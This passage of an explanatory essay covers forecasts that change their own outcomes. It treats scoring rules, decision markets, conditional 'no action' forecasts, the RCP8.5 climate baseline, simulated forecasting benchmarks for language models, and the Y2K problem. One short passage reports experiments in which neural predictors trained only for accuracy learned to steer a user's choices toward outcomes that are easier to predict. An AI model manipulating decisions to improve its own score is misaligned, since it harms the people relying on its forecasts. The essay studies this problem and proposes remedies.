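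The remaining condition is that a slightly wrong forecast of an easy outcome can beat an honest forecast of a hard one. The Brier score meets this condition, since a 21% forecast of a 2% risk has an expected score of 0.056, which is better than the 0.24 for an honest forecast of a 40% risk. Under these conditions, there is always some possible decision-maker for whom the best-scoring forecast misstates the risk, even given the action they take.

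The proof relies on a perverse decision-maker who takes the hard-to-predict action when the forecast is right and the easy-to-predict one when the forecast is wrong in a particular way. Few officials would do this on purpose, and the theorem doesn't measure how often ordinary decision-makers cause the problem. But it does mean that a scoring rule can't guarantee honesty without some knowledge of how people will use the forecast, data from more than one outcome, or a second forecaster.

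### Paying the forecaster by results

The town could tie the hydrologist's pay to its losses. Suppose a flood would cost 100 million dollars and the levee works would cost 10 million. The town expects to lose 40 million if it does nothing and 12 million if it acts. If it pays her a fixed fee minus 0.1% of its losses, she expects to lose 40,000 dollars of the fee if the town does nothing and 12,000 if it acts. She then wants the council to take the action that is best for the town, so she has no reason to mislead it. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a simpler version in which a single expert just recommends an action.

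Under this scheme, if the council chooses whichever action the forecasts make look best, no false forecast can earn more than the truth, but some earn just as much. If the hydrologist says 90% without the works and 30% with them, the council still acts and her expected pay is the same. To break such ties, Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for accuracy. It must be smaller than the smallest difference in expected pay between any two actions (28,000 dollars here), so that she never gains by changing the council's choice. The bonus gives her a reason to report the 2% accurately but no reason to take care over the 40%, because the council will do the works.

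The town must also be able to assign a value to every outcome. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that an outcome can change what decision-makers want or whether they can report it honestly.

Paying by results doesn't require repeated events, which helps with a catastrophe that can happen only once. But someone has to survive to collect the forfeit, and the forecaster can't forfeit more than she owns, so the incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. Her pay also provides no evidence about the risk. After a dry spring, she receives the same amount whether her no-action forecast was a careful 40% or a careless 90%.

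### Charging only for the error

Boeken and colleagues propose another remedy, removing the part of the score that the forecaster can improve by manipulating the outcome. If her employer could charge her only for the error, (x − p)², she would gain nothing by making the outcome more predictable. For the households, her best forecast would then be the accurate one, 30.8%, which would have no error.

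Her employer doesn't know p, but can estimate the error if the same situation occurs several times. If the council takes an action in n cases and a share s of them end in a flood, the estimate is

(s − x)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for the chance difference between even a perfect forecast and the observed share. The estimate is correct on average with as few as two cases for each action, although a single estimate can be far off. If the hydrologist correctly says 2% and one of two towns floods, the estimate is −0.02, which is better than a perfect score of 0. Boeken and colleagues show that the number of cases doesn't affect whether honesty has the best expected score, as long as there are at least two.

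The formula divides by zero when there is only one case, and no other formula can replace it. The expected value of any score based on a single yes-or-no outcome is linear in p, whereas the squared error is not. An employer could combine similar towns, but only by assuming that they all face the same risk. Combining cases is impossible for a catastrophe that can happen only once, which is where the forecast matters most. Even with many cases, the formula rewards honest forecasts only for actions that somebody takes.

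### Leaving the levee alone by lot

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, studies the use of markets to make decisions, an idea proposed by Robin Hanson. Suppose a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers, A and B, is more likely to finish a project on time. She opens one market on whether A would finish on time if hired and another on whether B would, then cancels the market for the developer she rejects. Experts earn money by making the prices more accurate.

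Suppose market prices are 60% for A and 80% for B, and an expert believes the correct prices are 70% and 80%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because B's price was already right. If the expert pretends B is incompetent and pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert profits from correcting A's price.

The researchers solve this by choosing the action at random, with odds that depend on the forecasts, and dividing each expert's score by the probability of the action taken. If the manager had a 5% chance of hiring A, the scores for A would be multiplied by 20. On average, this weight cancels out the action's chance of being chosen, so an expert can't gain by changing the odds. In the example from Boeken and colleagues, honest forecasts have a total expected penalty of 0.4375 whichever action is likelier, and the lie raises it to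 0.5275. Medical researchers use similar weights with patient records.

Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about everything only if every action has some chance of happening. Otherwise, two experts who disagreed only about an action nobody would take would have no reason to report different things. Chen and colleagues also prove that the market's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance of any action approaches zero.

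For the town, this means sometimes choosing at random to leave the levee alone. If the council did so one time in a hundred, the overall flood risk would rise from 2% to about 2.4%, and the score for a no-action forecast would be multiplied by a hundred. A town might accept that, but Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. A forecaster could reasonably doubt that a government would follow through on a lottery that required it to let a catastrophe happen. Even if the government held the lottery once, it would almost certainly draw protection, and nobody would learn whether the no-action forecast was sound.

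### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy is to subtract the average score of a forecaster's rivals from the forecaster's own score. A forecaster who steers the council towards an outcome that is easy to predict then gains nothing, because the rivals can predict it just as easily.

The council needs a rule for handling disagreement. In the simplest version that Hudson considers, it believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. In the example with true chances of success of 50% and 25%, if one forecaster falsely says 20% about the better action and the other honestly says 50%, the council believes the 50% and takes that action. The liar's expected score is then 0.09 worse than the rival's. Hudson proves that under this arrangement, in equilibrium (when no forecaster could gain by changing only their own report), the decision-maker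 always takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Unlike payment by results, the scoring rule doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good. He also proves that no other kind of scoring rule that is neutral between outcomes can achieve this.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, so it doesn't cover sincere disagreement. Suppose the hydrologist correctly puts the risk at 40% without the works and 2% with them, while the sceptic sincerely believes it is 2% either way. A council that believes the most favourable forecast leaves the levee alone. The sceptic then scores much worse than the hydrologist on average, but the town faces a 40% risk. If the council averages the two forecasts instead, it expects a 21% risk without the works, so it spends the 10 million dollars on them. Both forecasters then put the risk at 2% and get the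 same score, and nobody tests the sceptic's claim that doing nothing was safe.

Hudson's experiments used a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Neural networks predicted the outcomes, and a simulated user chose an action. Networks trained only for accuracy learned to influence the choice. Their accuracy on the chosen action rose, but their accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell, and the user's results stopped improving. Networks with the competitive objective kept improving on both measures. Competition still worked when random dropout of each network's units made the competing predictions differ slightly, which is modest evidence that the method tolerates some disagreement.

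A council can get honest forecasts about more of the actions it doesn't take by choosing partly at random. Hudson proves that, with competing forecasters, it can limit the random choice to actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth, so it never has to risk a catastrophe. But then forecasts for actions too dangerous to try have no guarantee of honesty, and these include the forecast for doing nothing if that would be disastrous.

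### When officials act on a market price

Officials can also take warnings from a market, and some economists have proposed that bank supervisors watch the prices of banks' debt for signs of trouble. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows how this can destroy the signal. Traders set a price according to what they expect the bank to be worth, including the value of any rescue they expect.

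Suppose a supervisor wants to rescue only banks that would be worth less than 50 without help, and that a rescue adds 20. A bank worth 40 will sell for 60 because traders expect the rescue, and a healthy bank worth 60 will also sell for 60. The supervisor can't tell from the price which bank needs help. But if he treats both banks alike, their values will differ by 20 and traders will price them differently. If the prices differ, he can identify the weak bank and rescue it, which makes the prices equal again. No set of prices is consistent with how he would respond to them. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trading, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for banks in a certain range of conditions.

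The supervisor can avoid this problem if he has information of his own. Banks with the same price differ by 20 in underlying value, so he can tell them apart if his own estimate is always within 10 of the truth. If his estimate is only just that accurate, he may still rescue too many banks when he watches share prices, or too few when he watches debt prices. The supervisor can't rely on the market alone, even though the model assumes that traders know each bank's condition perfectly.

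Bond and colleagues cite some evidence that prices behave this way. One study found that the price of weaker American banks' debt rose after an unexpectedly poor official rating, as it might if investors expected supervisors to step in. Other studies found only a weak relation between debt prices and risk where government support was more likely. These findings fit the model, though they don't show that supervisors misread prices as a result. In a preliminary paper, *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, Bond and Goldstein (2009) describe another way the signal can weaken. If the government corrects problems it learns about from prices, speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know.

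Committing in advance to a fixed rule, such as "rescue any bank below this price", doesn't solve the supervisor's problem. He would still have to depart from his preferred policy for banks across a range of conditions at least 20 wide. Publishing his own estimate helps only if it is fairly precise. However little he knows, he can solve the problem with a second market in a security that pays 1 if he intervenes and nothing if he doesn't, provided everyone can observe and verify the intervention. If a bank sells for 60 and this security sells for 1, the bank is worth 40 without help. If the security sells for 0, the bank is worth 60.

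An unconditional flood forecast has the same ambiguity as the price of 60, because a 10% risk might describe a safe river or a dangerous one whose levee the town is expected to raise. The hydrologist's earlier forecast of 10.5% combined a 90% chance that the town would act, a 5% risk if it did and a 60% risk if it didn't. Anyone who knew the 10.5%, the 90% and the 5% could recover her no-action forecast as (0.105 − 0.9 × 0.05) / 0.1 = 0.60. But when action is likely, a small error in its estimated probability can change the result a lot. Using 95% instead of 90% would give an impossible no-action risk of 115%.

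## Forecasts that assume no action

The hydrologist can publish both risks herself, say 40% if the council leaves the levee alone and 2% if the council raises it, so that the council doesn't have to work them out from an unconditional forecast. This also helps when no single forecast could be accurate.

### Why stating the action helps

Her bulletin affects the flood risk only through the council's decision. For a given decision, the risk is the same whether the bulletin was alarming or reassuring, so both numbers stay accurate however the council reacts.

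Boeken and colleagues solve their Covid-19 example by having the forecaster publish one forecast for each policy: many cases are certain without social distancing, and few are certain with it. Policymakers choose distancing because it has the better forecast, and few cases follow. The other forecast is also correct, because an outbreak would have followed if they had done nothing.

They also prove when the remedy is certain to be available to a forecaster who knows which things influence which, but not how strongly. An accurate set of forecasts, one for each action, is certain to exist if and only if someone who already knows the action would learn nothing more about the harm from the forecast.

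The forecast fails this test if it affects the harm other than through the council's action. Suppose the harm is damage to people's belongings. An alarming no-action forecast might lead households to carry their furniture upstairs, so the damage would depend on the forecast even if the council did nothing. The hydrologist could redefine the harm as water coming over the levee, which moving furniture doesn't affect. Or she could add the households' response to her conditions, but each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of forecasts, so ten conditions would require 1,024 forecasts.

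The theorem concerns only whether accurate forecasts exist. But Boeken and colleagues' impossibility theorem for ordinary scoring rules implies that a forecaster may still score better by publishing inaccurate ones.

### Four meanings of "no action"

People use "if no action is taken" to mean at least four different things. Suppose the town already has a levee and some pumps, its budget includes a new pumping station, and the council is considering a higher levee, which would cut the risk of a flood over the next ten years to 5%. The hydrologist thinks there is an even chance that the council will raise the levee without prompting from her.

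| Meaning of "no action" | What happens in the town | Risk of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything at all | It stops repairing the levee and turns off the pumps | 90% |
| Nobody takes further measures | It maintains what it has but builds nothing new | 60% |
| Current policy continues | It also builds the pumping station in its budget | 40% |
| Nobody reacts to this forecast | The council does whatever it would have done without the forecast | 22.5% |

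The last figure is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05. If publication makes the council 90% likely to raise the levee, the unconditional forecast is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 8.5%. All five numbers follow from the same beliefs about the river, and a reporter could describe four of them as the risk "if no action is taken".

The right baseline depends on the decision. A council deciding whether to raise the levee should compare 5% with 40%, because the pumping station will be built either way. A town deciding whether to abolish its flood department needs the 90% figure. Comparing 5% with 90% to justify a higher levee wrongly includes the protection provided by the existing levee and the pumps.

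Forecasters who don't state their baseline may appear to disagree about the danger when they disagree only about what people will do. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this explains part of the wide spread in forecasts of AI risk.

Researchers who study oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, have examined the fourth meaning separately. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes sometimes hiding the system's answer from everybody and training it only on those occasions. In one experiment, an oracle predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 100 with the prediction hidden, a well-trained oracle predicts 100. But if the public reads that prediction, the company earns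 130. Only a prediction of 175 would still be accurate after the public had read it.

The hydrologist could seal some of her bulletins and score herself only on those, although this would leave some towns without a warning. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises a more basic objection to questions that assume nobody reads the answer. Once we read the answer, that assumption is false, and if the outcome depends on what we believe, the answer describes a world we are not in. The paper argues for asking what will happen once somebody has read the answer, and then dealing with the possibility that several answers are accurate.

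This objection seems right for a council that reads the 22.5%, because it can't go back to not having read it. But the objection doesn't apply to the 40%, since the council can read that figure and still leave the levee as it is. The fourth meaning is more useful to a historian who wants to know what difference publication made than to somebody who has to decide what to do.

### Observing that nobody acted and supposing that nobody acts

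Even when everyone agrees on what counts as action, the phrase "if nobody acts" is ambiguous. Suppose a danger is severe with probability 0.3 and mild otherwise. Without protective action, the chance of harm is 0.8 if severe and 0.05 if mild. The people exposed can often tell which kind they face, so they act in 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Severe | Mild | All |
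|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Cases where nobody acts | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Harm in those cases | 24 | 31.5 | 55.5 |
| Harm if nobody acted in any case | 240 | 35 | 275 |

If nobody acted, the risk would be 275 in 1,000, or 27.5%. Among the cases where nobody did act, the risk is 55.5 in 660, or 8.4%. The second figure is lower because people mostly did nothing when the danger was mild. Their inaction is therefore evidence of a milder danger, but an official can't make the danger milder by telling people to do nothing.

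Confusing the two can make protection look harmful. Suppose that action cuts the chance of harm to 20% in severe cases and 1% in mild ones. Harm then occurs in 16.1% of the cases where people acted, nearly twice the 8.4% in the cases where they didn't. But the risk would be 6.7% if everybody acted and 27.5% if nobody did.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* criticizes futarchy, the proposal to choose policies by the prices in conditional prediction markets. It argues that a conditional probability gives the chance of one event if you observe another, which may differ from the chance if you bring the other event about. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which traders bet on whether somebody will attack the United States with a nuclear weapon if voters elect Hillary Clinton. Whether Kim Jong-un still rules North Korea affects both her chance of winning and the chance of an attack.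 The market price of one third partly reflects what her election would reveal about North Korea, so it doesn't measure the effect of electing her.

Forecasting websites reward forecasts of the observed risk. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that forecasters on the site answer one question twice, first supposing that a "parent" question resolves yes and then that it resolves no. The site scores only the answer that matches how the parent question resolved. If the parent question is whether people will act, and they don't, a forecaster who gave the harm an 8.4% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.077. A forecaster who gave the 27.5% that an official would need has a worse expected score of 0.113.

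Metaculus says that a good pair may consist of two events driven by a single factor, and it doesn't claim to measure causes. In its example, forecasters gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it didn't. A court ruling against Google could produce both events, so the 12-point gap can't be read as the damage Bing would do.

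The observed risk also changes with the forecast. If a weaker warning had led people to act in only 50% of severe cases, the risk in the cases where nobody acted would be 19.4% instead of 8.4%, although the danger would be the same. This is the subtler way to fail Boeken and colleagues' test, because severity influences both the action and the harm. The supposed risk is 27.5% with either warning.

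A forecaster can close the gap between the two risks by conditioning on severity as well as action, if someone can determine the severity afterwards. She can also forecast just before the decision, with the same information as the people making it. She then learns nothing new about the danger from their choice, so the two risks are equal.

### The branch that nobody sees

Once the town has raised its levee, a no-action forecast describes a spring that will not happen. Boeken and colleagues call a set of forecasts observationally correct if it is right for every action that has some chance of occurring after publication, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the others. If a warning makes the council certain to act, inaction becomes one of those other actions, and no record of the town's floods can test the no-action forecast.

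The hydrologist can partly get around this by also forecasting something the action doesn't change. A higher levee protects the houses without meaningfully changing the river's height, so a gauge can show whether the water would have topped the old levee. This works because the threat still arrives. It wouldn't work for a health service that stops an epidemic at its source, because there would be no wave of infections to measure.

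Towns that failed to act offer another kind of evidence, but they may have held back because they knew their own danger was mild. In that case, their record would give something like the 8.4% rather than the 27.5%. An investigator has to find towns that did nothing for an unrelated reason, such as a contractor's bankruptcy.

Critics can also object that a no-action clause protects any claim from being proved wrong. Suppose a forecaster announces a 90% chance of disaster unless people act. If no disaster comes, she can usually find something that somebody did, such as filling a few sandbags or setting up a committee, and say it prevented the disaster.

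She can't do this if she listed the actions beforehand. If nobody takes them and the spring is dry, her 90% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. If the council takes them and the town floods anyway, her forecast for the case where the council acts scores badly.

But a list gives her little reason to be careful about the no-action number when she expects people to act. Suppose she believes the no-action risk is 60%, publishes 90%, and thinks the council has a 90% chance of acting. The exaggeration affects her score only if the council doesn't act, so it adds 0.1 × 0.3², or 0.009, to her expected penalty. The objection therefore partly applies even to a forecaster who states her conditions, and her no-action number needs support from evidence other than her score.

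### Does a condition weaken the warning?

As Schubert observed, a conditional warning may alarm people less than a flat prediction, because they assume that somebody will act. The council can take much less comfort in that assumption if the forecast names it as the body that has to act. With two probabilities, the council can also see how much difference its decision makes. A fall from 60% to 5% is a reason to build, whereas a flat 60% might describe a town that will probably flood whatever anyone does. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues similarly that conditional forecasts would show decision-makers how much they could change the risk.

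Repeated unconditional predictions may also lead the public to discount later warnings, if people remember the warnings about averted floods as errors. Schubert offers no evidence on whether this effect outweighs the weaker alarm caused by a conditional warning.

### RCP8.5 and the baseline that aged

A no-action forecast can also mislead if its baseline is implausible. The best-known dispute about this concerns RCP8.5, a scenario in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100.

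Every few years, climate modelling groups run a coordinated set of simulations of the future, using emissions assumptions from a shared set of scenarios (Hausfather, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, 2026). Work on the set that includes RCP8.5 dates from 2007, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) wanted scenarios that spanned the published literature (RealClimate, *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, 2026). The developers lacked the time to start from scratch, so they chose a few pathways that together covered 99% of published scenarios and left the social and economic stories behind those pathways for later.

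RCP8.5 was therefore the top of a range, but many people described it as "business as usual", meaning the path the world would follow without climate policies. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes a 2021 defence of that description by two prominent American scientists, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt. A reader could easily take "business as usual" to mean what scientists expected to happen, although the assumption of no climate policies was becoming less accurate.

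In April 2026, van Vuuren and colleagues set out the next generation of scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. Their high scenarios explore high-end risks, the medium ones start from current policy, and the low ones match current international agreements. Pielke quotes their judgement that emissions as high as in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

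Pielke took this as an admission that tens of thousands of research papers rest on "a foundation of sand". RealClimate dismissed this reading as bad faith, because modellers update the scenarios for every round of simulations and had planned this update for years. US President Donald Trump soon joined the argument, declaring "good riddance" on social media. Prater (2026), in *Factcheck*, called Trump's claims about the scenario and the IPCC false.

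Calling a scenario implausible doesn't settle who was right, because a scenario can be implausible for two reasons. Emissions might have been heading that high until governments adopted climate policies and renewables became cheap, in which case RCP8.5 could have been a reasonable no-action scenario that people then avoided. Or emissions might never have risen that far even without policies, which would make it a poor no-action scenario from the start. Van Vuuren and colleagues include climate policy among their reasons, which points to the first explanation. Pielke rejects both policy and cheap renewables as reasons, which leaves him with something like the second. Choosing between them requires an estimate of what emissions would have been without the policies, because lower actual emissions are compatible with both.

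RealClimate explains that the old no-policy baseline stopped being useful as governments adopted climate policies. When few policies existed, assuming no policy was much the same as assuming current policy. According to RealClimate, ranges based on current policies, current aspirations and possible backsliding are now more useful. Similarly, once the town has pumps, the 90% risk applies only if the town gets rid of them. The figure can help show what past spending achieved, but it is misleading in a headline about the years ahead.

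A forecast that assumes no action should include the baseline's date, a definition of "no action", and an estimate of how likely people are to behave as the baseline assumes. Climate scenarios usually come without such probabilities, so readers have had to supply their own, and some have treated the top of the range as the central estimate.

### Running the other branch in a simulated world

In a simulation, researchers can observe both branches. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) do this in *ForecastBench-Sim* with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several civilisations build cities, develop technologies and fight one another. A forecaster receives a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, from 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. The game then continues, and its result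 determines the answer.

To test a supposition, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game at turn 60, change one thing in the copy, let it run and score the forecaster on the result. This measures the supposed risk because the researchers impose the change themselves, so no one in the game chooses it in response to the game's circumstances. They distinguish this from conditional forecasts about changes that arise naturally across many games. They plan to test those too, but their first release doesn't include them.

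The pilot made two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 extra gold. For each of nine language models, it tested whether the forecast that took account of the change came closer to the outcome in the altered game than the model's ordinary forecast. Taking account of the change improved all nine models' forecasts on average, with gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

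Lee and colleagues also ran a control on another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to check whether merely adding an "if" clause affected its forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with an empty one, but it worsened to 0.360 when the condition was a switch to a republic. They conclude that the model was responding to the content of the change and not just to the wording. That seems fair, but a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the model's forecasts for the altered world were poor. They could still be better than the ordinary forecasts if those would have scored even worse in that world.

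Even without any change, the games are hard to forecast. Across the nine models, the average Brier score was 0.205 for turn 90 and 0.264 for turn 270. The models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use such models to forecast disasters. At the two longest horizons, about half of the civilisations' treasuries fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast.

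Lee and colleagues call their two changes a demonstration, not a fully powered test. The worlds are simplified, the rules stay fixed, and the opponents are simple programs, so skill at this game may not carry over to settings where people adapt. More importantly for self-defeating forecasts, nobody in the game reads the forecast, so the benchmark can test whether a forecaster knows what would follow from an action, but not whether she can allow for how people react to the forecast itself.

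The outcome in a single altered copy also depends partly on luck. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on a similar kind of simulated world, runs four versions of each suitable saved game: one with no change, a repeat of that unchanged version, one with a real change, and one with a trivial change as a placebo. Reloading or editing a game can alter the random numbers it uses afterwards, so two copies may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Lee and colleagues suggest running each world many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event occurs. This would closely estimate the event's true probability, which nobody can observe for a real town.

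*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), another new benchmark, uses 100 series of measurements from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. It calculates the effect of each change with equations imposed on the series, instead of rerunning a copied world, because the simulators proved unreliable for this purpose. For example, some interventions in the power-grid simulator failed outright, and random noise obscured the effects.

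Its results still bear on no-action forecasts. Each of its 37,665 tasks gives a model a history in which certain conditions changed and a quantity responded, then asks for the response to one more change. Some of these final changes repeat an earlier one, and others go beyond anything in the history. Ashok and colleagues measure skill as the percentage reduction in error compared with repeating the last observed value. Skill ranged from 48% to 85% on familiar changes and from −7% to 50% on unfamiliar ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, dropped from 84.8% to 50.3%. Its skill was 19% when five conditions moved to unfamiliar values together, compared with 75% when only one did. Longer histories raised its skill on unfamiliar changes from 24% to 58%.

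A no-action forecast often resembles the unfamiliar case. If a town has maintained its levee for a century, its records include no decade without maintenance. A forecast that assumes current policy continues stays much closer to the record, so the 40% in the hydrologist's table probably deserves more trust than the 90% for no action. This is an inference from simulated machinery to towns, but the difficulty of forecasting beyond past experience isn't unique to machinery.

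Other researchers have looked for ways to judge what-if answers without an outcome. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) scores a forecast on whether it is consistent with both the past record and the supposed condition, because no true future exists to compare it with. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces a separate benchmark, also called WhatIf-Bench, with 220 open-ended questions. It judges the causal explanation, not only the final answer. Both methods can catch an incoherent forecast, but a coherent, well-explained forecast of the flood that would have happened could still be wrong by 50 points.

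### A template for a pair of forecasts

The hydrologist can avoid most of these ambiguities by filling in a form before the council decides. Suppose the old levee is 6 metres high, the proposed one is 7 metres, and the town floods only if the river rises above the levee.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | The town council |
| Action | Raise the whole levee from 6 to 7 metres |
| Deadline for the action | 1 March |
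| Harm | River water enters at least ten homes between 1 March and 30 June, according to the county's damage survey |
| Baseline if the council doesn't act | The town maintains the present levee and pumps and builds nothing new |
| Probability of harm if the council acts | 5% |
| Probability of harm if it doesn't | 60% |
| Probability that it acts | 90% |
| Measurement available either way | The river's highest level at the town gauge |

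The form should also state that the 60% assumes the council does nothing, and doesn't rely on what its inaction might reveal. The hydrologist should see whatever the council's engineers know before she fills in the form. Otherwise, if the council quietly learned that the river was harmless and so didn't build, her no-action forecast would look worse than it was.

She must also decide how to treat partial action. If the council raises the levee by only half a metre, neither her forecast for inaction nor her forecast for action applies. She could add a third forecast for that case, or agree beforehand to score neither. She has to choose before the spring, while she doesn't yet know which rule would give her a better score.

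Her Brier score uses the 60% forecast if the council misses the deadline and the 5% forecast if it acts. Her three probabilities also imply an unconditional forecast of 10.5%, which can be scored whatever the council does.

The gauge is most useful in the most likely case, where the council builds and no flood follows. Her 60% was also the chance that the river would rise above 6 metres. If it peaks at 6.4 metres, the old levee would have failed, and residents can see that the money wasn't wasted. If it peaks at 5.2 metres, the old levee would have held, and her forecast scores 0.36, under the same rule as any other.

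## What a disaster that did not happen shows: the year 2000 computer problem

Few warnings can be checked against a direct measurement of the hazard, such as a river gauge reading. Usually people have only the outcome to go by, and if no harm occurs, how much that should count against the warning depends on what they did beforehand to prevent it.

Suppose a warner puts the risk of a disaster at 80% if nobody acts and 10% if people do. A sceptic puts it at 2% either way. An onlooker thinks each is equally likely to be right. If people act and no disaster follows, the warner had given that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 98%. Bayes' rule weights each view by the chance that person gave to what happened, so the onlooker's confidence in the warner moves from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.98), or 48%. The onlooker has learned almost nothing about who is right. If nobody acts and no disaster follows,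 the warner had given that outcome only a 20% chance, and confidence in the warner falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.98), or 17%.

The 48% gives neither side much support. The quiet outcome is far from proof that the danger was imaginary, but it doesn't vindicate the warning either, because it slightly lowered the onlooker's confidence. If outcomes in different places are independent, one place that did nothing and escaped is as informative as about nineteen that acted and escaped.

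Most real places do something in between, so much depends on how far the warner thinks their efforts cut the risk.

| What people did | Risk according to the warner | Confidence in the warner after no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the warner asked for | 10% | 48% |
| A good deal | 30% | 42% |
| A little | 60% | 29% |
| Nothing | 80% | 17% |

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is a good case for this reasoning because some countries and organisations prepared far more than others.

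### The two-digit year

In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem traced the fault to the high cost of computer memory in the 1950s and 1960s. Programmers stored only the last two digits of the year to save space. They expected organisations to replace the programs long before the century ended, but many organisations kept them.

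A program that stored 2000 as 00 could treat it as 1900. For someone born in 1935, it would calculate an age of 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999 and 00 − 35 = −35 a year later. It might then print nonsense, reject the record or stop working, depending on its code.

The obvious repair was to find every two-digit year and add the missing digits. Before 2000, The New York Review of Books described this as simple in concept but huge and tedious in practice, because dates were buried in obscure parts of so many programs. A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule, such as reading 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and everything else as the 1900s. It was cheaper still to set a computer's clock back to an earlier year, which hid the fault for a while, or to wait and fix whatever broke, a policy known as "fix on failure".

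Chips built into other equipment, such as lifts, medical devices and factory controls, were a separate worry. There were about 50 billion microchips in the world, and nobody could inspect them all.

### Forecasts of errors and forecasts of collapse

Y2K forecasts varied widely. The most modest was that date errors would be common. Some people expected the errors to stop essential services and cause a recession, and a few expected society to collapse. The modest forecast is only about software, but the others also depend on how people cope when software fails. For a date error to cause a recession, the affected company must be unable to work by hand, its customers must be unable to wait, and the trouble must spread to other companies faster than anyone can repair it.

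The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, cites Edward Yardeni's 1997 testimony to the US Senate as an example of the prediction that computer failures would do severe economic damage, and the Christian fundamentalist writer Gary North as an example of apocalyptic predictions. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's special committee, saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, a range so wide that almost any outcome would have fit it.

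The committee was more specific by early 1999. According to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, Internet Scout's notice of the committee's first report, the committee expected some disruption in the United States but no major or long-term breakdown of essential services. It expected the most serious effects abroad and worried particularly about Russian nuclear power and missile systems. These forecasts were unconditional, since they allowed for the repairs people were making.

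John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's effort, made a no-action forecast. Quiggin quotes him saying in January 2000 that "the world as we knew it would end" if nobody had done more than they had two years earlier. Koskinen had consistently held this position, so he wasn't inventing an excuse after a quiet New Year. His baseline is also unusually clear, because it includes the repairs people had made by early 1998 and no later ones.

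### What people spent and what failed

The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), also gives higher estimates from private firms, including one of $150–225 billion from the consultancy Gartner. A *Newsweek* journalist estimated worldwide spending at $500 billion. These figures are rough and include money that organisations would have spent on new computers a little later anyway. Australia's official estimate was 12 billion Australian dollars, which Quiggin suspects is too high because the federal government spent only about 0.5 billion, though its effort was more systematic than most.

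Date errors were common. Surveys before the rollover found that over 70% of American companies had experienced them, and afterwards the Senate committee collected hundreds of reports. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down after reading the date as 1 January 1900. A date fault at a bank delayed $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme, by a day. A ground station for American spy satellites failed. Hospitals in Egypt had trouble with dialysis machines, and the central court in Bari, Italy, accidentally erased its 1999 data. In France, over 15% of small businesses reported malfunctions.

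Most organisations corrected their faults quickly, and the committee found no serious disruption anywhere. It couldn't verify each incident or confirm that Y2K had caused it. Its list of incidents includes a half-hour power cut in Nevada, which might have happened in any winter. The list also includes damage from the repairs themselves. In Milwaukee, software that the telephone company had updated for 2000 put so many errors in the government listings that the company agreed to reprint them.

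The forecast for embedded chips failed in a different way. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2–3% of chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. Across 50 billion chips, that would mean about 500,000 failures instead of at least a billion. If the tested chips had not been repaired, preparation does not explain the difference, and the first projection was wrong. Engineers found the lower rate before the date arrived by testing the chips directly.

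### The places that prepared little

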